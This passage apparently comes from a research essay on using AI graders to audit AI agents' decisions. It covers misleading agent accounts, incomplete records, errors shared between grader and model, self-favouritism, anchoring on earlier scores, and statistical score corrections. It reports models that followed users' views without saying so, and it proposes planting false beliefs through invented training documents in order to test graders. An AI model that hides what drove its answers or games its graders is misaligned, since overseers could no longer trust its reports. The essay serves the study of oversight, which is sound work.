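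Citations also don't prove that the model based its decision on the cited evidence. Gema and colleagues instructed models to name the source of relevant information and explain how it had shaped the answer. The gap between tools and user messages narrowed in seven of the 15 models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the models became more likely to follow the user's message without saying so.

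### Grading without the agent's account

If an agent's account can mislead a grader, a developer can remove the account and show the grader only the task, the tool outputs and the actions. The evidence-relative standard allows this because a grader can decide whether testing the patch was the best choice given the evidence without knowing why the agent tested it.

Removing the reasoning may reduce accuracy only slightly. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna rate how far each answer was tailored to the user's views, with and without the answering model's reasoning. With the reasoning, the grader's AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.73. The reasoning added at most 0.019 when signs of those views came from the user's message, and it made no clear difference when they came through a tool. A weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, gained between 0.020 and 0.027 from the reasoning in every condition. Judging whether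 an agent made a sound choice is a different task, so removing the reasoning could reduce accuracy more there.

Some audits do need the agent's account. Without it, a grader can't tell whether the agent tested the patch because it understood the risk or because it tests everything. The agent's reasoning may also be the only record that it recalled something from training, such as that this supplier's patches often fail. Anything the agent told a user is part of its conduct, so the grader has to see those messages to judge them.

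The developer could have the grader record a verdict based on the log before it sees the agent's account. The grader could then change that verdict only by pointing to something it had missed in the log, or to recalled knowledge that it could check.

### Testing whether a record is good enough

A record is good enough for a particular kind of decision if a grader would seldom change its verdict after seeing everything else the model had. If V(*r*) is the verdict from the record and V(*e*) is the verdict from the complete evidence, then

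> rate of verdicts that the record changes = P(V(*r*) ≠ V(*e*))

In ordinary use, developers can't measure how often an incomplete record changes a grader's verdict, because they don't have the complete evidence. Researchers could measure it in a simulated environment where they save every input the agent receives. The same grader would judge several hundred patch decisions in separate sessions, twice from the complete evidence and once from the ordinary record. Repeating the judgment on the complete evidence would show how many verdicts change by chance. If 4% of verdicts changed when the evidence was identical and 15% changed when the grader had only the record, information missing from the record would account for most of that 15%.

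The researchers could then plant each kind of fault in some of the cases. They could put a warning on a page that some agents open and others don't, replace a true summary of a test with a false one, or supply a status page that is a week old. The grader should notice the unopened page, the false summary and the old date. If the status page has no date and nothing contradicts it, the grader should approve a decision that relied on it. Sound cases with no planted faults would show how often the grader raises false alarms.

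Rerunning the agent can reveal that the log is missing evidence. Researchers would give fresh copies of the model only what the log contains and see how often the copies make the same choice. If the agent installs the patch in 25 of 30 runs in the original environment but in only 5 of 30 runs from the log, the log is missing something that influenced the agent.

Reruns can also test what drove a choice. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) do this by editing a prompt and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses when the code's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". A full investigation cost about $1–2. When the researchers applied the method to models that write out their reasoning, they found many behaviours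 whose causes were hard to predict from that reasoning. None of the three tools they tested for reading a model's internal activity helped an AI predict the effects of such edits better than the transcript alone did, so for now it may be necessary to run the experiment.

Reruns can miss the evidence an audit most needs. If the agent saw a warning and ignored it, removing the warning from the log will not change how often the agent installs the patch, even though the warning could change the verdict on its decision. A rerun also cannot reveal evidence that the agent never looked for. To test for missed evidence, someone who has not seen the run should list the available sources worth checking, and the researchers should compare that list with the log.

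## When the grader and the model make the same mistakes

A complete and accurate record doesn't help if the grader misreads it in the same way as the model. If both take a serious warning about a patch for a routine one, the grader's approval only repeats the model's mistake, even though it looks like confirmation from a second reader.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 200 are wrong, so its true accuracy is 80%. If the grader passes every right answer and misses 10% of the wrong ones, it passes 820 answers and reports an accuracy of 82%. If it misses half of the wrong answers because it makes the same mistakes as the model, it passes 900 and reports 90%.

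The grader that reports 90% has given 100 wrong verdicts. A grader that got one verdict in ten wrong at random would also give about 100, but it would reject about 80 right answers and pass only about 20 wrong ones. A second grader would expose most of those mistakes by disagreeing if its errors were unrelated, but if it made the same mistakes as the model, it would expose none of the shared ones. Its agreement would then make the verdicts look more reliable than they are.

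Shared errors can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a competing model gets only 150 of the 1,000 questions wrong, and the grader, which has less in common with it, misses 10% of those errors. The competitor scores 86.5% and ranks below the less accurate model, which scored 90%. A developer who trains on these grades will reward the mistakes that the grader shares.

### How a grader comes to share an error

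| Cause | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar training | The agent and the grader both learned to treat this kind of warning as routine | A grader that reads such warnings differently, or data on how often they precede a failure |
| The same false document | Both rely on an out-of-date status page | Another source |
| An earlier score or verdict | The grader sees that another grader has already approved the decision | Withholding the earlier verdict |
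| Favour for its own outputs | The grader is lenient because it, or a close relative, wrote the explanation | A grader from another developer |

A developer can often deal with the last three causes by changing what the grader sees or whose work it grades. Similar training is harder to remove, because the developer may not know which beliefs the two models share. It is also the cause with the most evidence.

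### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It uses 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When both models were wrong on a HELM question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

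Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people who miss a question probably tend to choose those too. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when the models came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, since two good models would then agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong.

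To see how shared errors affect grading, Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. A judge of this kind passes a wrong answer that matches its own and fails a right answer that it missed, so

> score − true accuracy = P(both wrong, with the same answer) − P(model right, judge wrong)

Suppose a judge grades a model's answers against its own, and the judge is right on 80% of the questions and the model on 60%. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 8% of the questions, and only the model is right on 12%. The judge wrongly accepts 4.8% of the answers and wrongly rejects 12%, so it underrates the model by 12 − 4.8 = 7.2 points. But if the model fails on most of the questions the judge gets wrong, both might be wrong on 16% of the questions, with only the model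 right on 4%. The judge then overrates the model by 9.6 − 4 = 5.6 points.

The real judges' ratings were closer to the second calculation. The judges tended to overrate models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and to underrate more accurate ones.

### A measure of similarity

Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so raw agreement says little about shared mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA that corrects for this:

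> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To find the observed agreement on a question, one multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. The average over all questions goes into the formula. If *a₁* and *a₂* are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and every question has *n* options, then

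> chance agreement = *a₁a₂* + (1 − *a₁*)(1 − *a₂*) / (*n* − 1)

For two models that are 80% accurate on ten-option questions, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/9 ≈ 0.644. If they actually agree 76% of the time, κ is about 0.33. The same 76% agreement between two models that are 50% accurate gives a κ of about 0.67, because they have to share many wrong answers to agree that often.

Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without a reference answer. They measured each model's true accuracy and its similarity to the judge on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice versions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B had scored 51%.

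Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar to it, and the link remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more accurate ones also made more similar mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that these correlations do not establish causation, which would require a way to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable. The models in both studies are well behind current ones.

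### Nine judges, two votes

When one judge is unreliable, people often use several and take a majority vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The judges classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label served as the right answer.

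If *k* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, their votes carry about as much information as

> *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair. On 29 of those 51, all nine gave the same wrong label. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs, so a unanimous verdict was wrong 9.1% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although a developer would need known answers to identify that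 judge.

More elaborate ways of combining the votes helped little. The best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes.

### A different kind of judge

A judge that works differently might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which read a scoring guide and return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. The paper compared them with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on work that people had already rated, including essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers.

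The researchers compared each decision model's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of graded ratings, 84 per model, with three language models' verdicts on the same items. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). To estimate what independent errors would produce, the researchers checked how often each language model gave that same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. That rate was 50.3%. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

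Some of these shared errors may come from the instructions. On a set of learners' essays, people put 36.3% of their ratings in the top two levels, while Jev and the three language models put at most 4.2% there. The human raters may have followed conventions that the judges' scoring guide left out. If so, clearer instructions could help more than a new judge. The Decider's ratings were much closer to the human ones, though nobody has explained why. Its training data include examples labelled by a model closely related to GPT-5.6 Luna, so it isn't fully independent of the judges it was compared with.

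### Earlier scores

Graders with unrelated training can still make the same error if one sees the other's verdict. This happens easily, for instance when a system sends a rejected draft back for revision and leaves the old score in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was a pass. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a made-up earlier score, drawn at random from the range below 4.

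Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in that condition. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. The experiment can't separate the effect of the score from that of the attempt number beside it, but describing the text only as a revision generally had a smaller effect.

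A test on real data shows how one system's mistakes spread to the next. A company's classifier had mislabelled 222 samples from messaging campaigns. GPT-4.1 labelled 48 of them correctly when it saw no earlier label, but only 25 when it saw the classifier's wrong label. On another set, GPT-4.1 classified 167 samples correctly without help, but switched to a wrong label on 17 of them when it was shown one.

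An instruction to disregard earlier verdicts helped unevenly. It prevented the average loss of accuracy on samples the classifier had labelled correctly. On mislabelled samples, however, GPT-4.1 still made fewer corrections when it saw the wrong label (50, down from 66). In a test with numerical scores, the instruction did not help, and step-by-step reasoning made the shift larger.

An earlier verdict can be real evidence, like the expert's note that misled graders that had tools (see "The case for a grader that gathers its own evidence"). But a grader that has seen it is no longer an independent check, so a developer who wants to use both verdicts should collect them separately.

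### Favour for its own outputs

A judge that gives its own answers the highest scores may be biased, or its answers may be the best. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to tell these apart. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then scored all the answers, and three trained people rated each answer on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness. Leaving out an adjustment for the quality being rated, the model they fitted was

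> judge's score = judge's usual level + β × human score + γ if the answer is its own + λ if it comes from a relative

In their illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. When people rate two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other model's 0.4. Without the human ratings, an evaluator would miss the bias if the judge's answers were worse than average and overestimate it if they were better.

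As judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. These biases were small, but so were the differences between models' scores. The scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet can differ by as little as 0.02 points, which is about the size of the bias.

The value of γ does not show why a judge is lenient. The judge might prefer its own style or accept its own false statements as true. The bias in the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was larger for logical correctness, which includes factual accuracy, as expected if shared mistakes were partly responsible. But a lack of information can't be the whole explanation, because the grader still seemed to favour its own answers when Zhou and colleagues gave it privileged information.

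### Fact checks and decision audits

Shared errors are easiest to see in a fact check. If a model answers that ambulances in Japan charge a fee and the grader makes the same mistake, the grader will pass the false answer. A reference answer fixes this if the grader follows it. Shared errors are harder to correct in a decision audit, which usually has no equivalent of a reference answer. If the agent and the grader both estimate from the evidence that a patch is 99.5% likely to be safe, when the evidence supports only 95%, the grader will wrongly approve installing it untested.

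A misreading shared by the grader and the model changes the audit's verdict only if it changes which option looks best. The verdict is still correct when the model relied on a false document it had no reason to doubt (see "Whether the record shows what the model saw and did").

Models appear to share errors of judgment as well as errors of fact. In Kohli's task, judges had to decide what one sentence implied about another, which required no outside facts about a case. On the pairs that every judge got wrong, 51% of the wrong verdicts were "contradiction", although that was the right label for only 16.5% of all pairs. An auditor with that habit would see conflicts in an agent's evidence that most people would not.

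Kim, Garg and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and rated 450 of the pairings themselves. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences between each model's ratings and the human ones had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates what the models share, because both models are compared with the same human ratings. If a human rating was unusually harsh, every model would appear to err in the same direction.

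None of these studies compared fact checks and decision audits on the same cases, so they can't show which is more affected by shared mistakes. One advantage of the audit is that the grader can sometimes look up a general failure rate instead of relying on an impression it shares with the agent.

### Graders from other families

Choosing a grader from another developer is a sensible precaution against favouritism, but it seems to remove only a small part of the shared error. In Kohli's panel, the errors of judges from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different families. The three pairs with the most similar errors were all from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven judges were together worth 1.93 votes, less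 than the original nine judges had been worth.

A developer would do better to measure which graders make different mistakes. Correlations between pairs of judges in the panel ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. By the same formula, two judges with a correlation of 0.16 are worth 1.72 independent votes, while two with a correlation of 0.60 are worth 1.25. Different mistakes may also help in training. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on the labels of weaker ones, the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes.

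Different graders also disagree more often, and disagreements reveal errors even without an answer key. If two graders give opposite verdicts on the same answer, at least one is wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to whole tests. The method checks every possible tally of right answers and raises an alarm if none would let both graders meet a required standard, such as being right at least half the time on each type of case. The alarm can't identify which grader is faulty, and it may not go off when both make the same mistake.

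### Checking a sample by hand

Human reviewers are the obvious source of more independent verdicts. Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. But that study treated the majority human answer as correct, so a mistake that most people made would have counted as correct. People and models may well share some errors, since models learn from what people write.

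Many developers would have people review only the cases on which AI graders disagree, which misses any error that all the graders share. In Kohli's main test, reviewers would have checked 681 pairs and missed all 29 unanimous errors. A random sample of 50 unanimous pairs would have had a better than 99% chance of including at least one of those errors. If only 1% of the unanimous verdicts had been wrong, the chance would have been about 40%, so finding no errors in a sample of 50 is weak evidence that a strong panel shares none.

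### Correcting the score with known answers

A sample of known answers can also correct the grader's overall score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that epidemiologists use to correct for the errors of a screening test:

> corrected accuracy = (*p* + *q₀* − 1) / (*q₀* + *q₁* − 1)

Here *p* is the share of answers the grader passes, *q₁* is the share of right answers it passes, and *q₀* is the share of wrong answers it rejects. The grader that reports 90% passes every right answer and rejects half of the wrong ones, so the corrected figure is (0.9 + 0.5 − 1) / (0.5 + 1 − 1) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 80%. The grader that passes 10% of the wrong answers reports 82%, and its corrected figure is (0.82 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 1 − 1) = 0.72 / 0.9 = 80%.

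In practice, a developer has to estimate *q₀* and *q₁*, which adds uncertainty. Suppose people label another 200 of the model's answers, drawn at random, and find 160 right and 40 wrong. The method of Lee, Zeng and colleagues then gives the following 95% confidence intervals for the model's accuracy.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader that misses 10% of errors, corrected | 80% | 76–83% |
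| Grader that misses half of errors, corrected | 80% | 73–87% |
| The 200 human labels alone | 80% | 74–86% |

The correction narrows the interval with the better grader, but with the grader that shares half of the model's errors, the interval is wider than with human labels alone, so the developer might as well ignore that grader. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found the same problem with real judges. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to beat human labels alone on a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbots, although one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

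Another method, called PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to adjust them:

> estimate = accuracy in the labelled sample + λ × (grader's pass rate on all answers − its pass rate in the sample)

The weight λ falls towards zero as the grader gets worse. Suppose 78% of the labelled answers are right. The lenient grader passes 88% of the labelled answers and 90% of all the answers, so the labelled sample was probably a little harder than average. The best λ for this grader is about 0.89, which gives an estimate of 0.78 + 0.89 × 0.02 ≈ 79.8%.

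Both methods correct the average without changing the individual verdicts, so a developer will learn that about 100 of the 900 passed answers are wrong, but not which ones. That is enough for a leaderboard but not for training or for deciding which answers to show to users.

### Known answers from a different model

Human labels are expensive, so a developer may want to measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them for every model. This is unsafe when the grader shares one model's mistakes, because it will miss more of that model's errors than of another's. Suppose the developer measures *q₀* on the competing model from the earlier example, whose errors the grader catches 90% of the time. The correction gives the competitor's true accuracy of 85%, but it lowers the other model's score only from 90% to (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.9 ≈ 89%, so the worse model still ranks first.

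Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with real models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two AI judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the apparent gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points. One of the judges was Gemma 4 31B, so judges don't always give higher scores to models from their own family.

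PPI++, which used separate labels for each model, put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points. No method fully succeeded because the judges were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, especially Gemma 3's. Fiedler recommends reporting *q₀* + *q₁* − 1 for each model, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, along with the difference between the models' values. A large difference is a strong warning against sharing labels, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing is safe.

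### Measuring how far each remedy helps

Researchers could test whether shared beliefs cause missed errors by planting a false belief in some models. They would train copies of two different models on invented documents that describe a particular warning code as harmless, and keep other copies trained on nothing about that code. Every copy would then act as the agent in some simulated patch decisions and as the grader in others. If graders missed more bad decisions only when both they and the agent had been trained on the false documents, the shared belief would be the cause. This design also avoids the difficulty Goel and colleagues describe, because one false belief about a warning code should hardly change a model's general ability.

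For each case, each grader would judge in one session whether the agent's claim that the patch was safe is true, and in another whether installing the patch was a sound decision. The simulation would supply the right answer to both questions. Comparing the two miss rates would show whether shared beliefs do more damage to fact checks or to decision audits.

To compare the remedies, the researchers would give each the same budget and count the bad decisions it approved and the sound ones it rejected. A panel of models from other families would have to beat its own best member, chosen on separate cases. Human reviewers would work without seeing the AI verdicts, and the simulated cases would show which mistakes the reviewers share with the models. Statistical correction would have to estimate the true rate of bad decisions more accurately than the same human labels did alone. The researchers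 would test it first with labels collected for the model under test, then with labels collected for another model.
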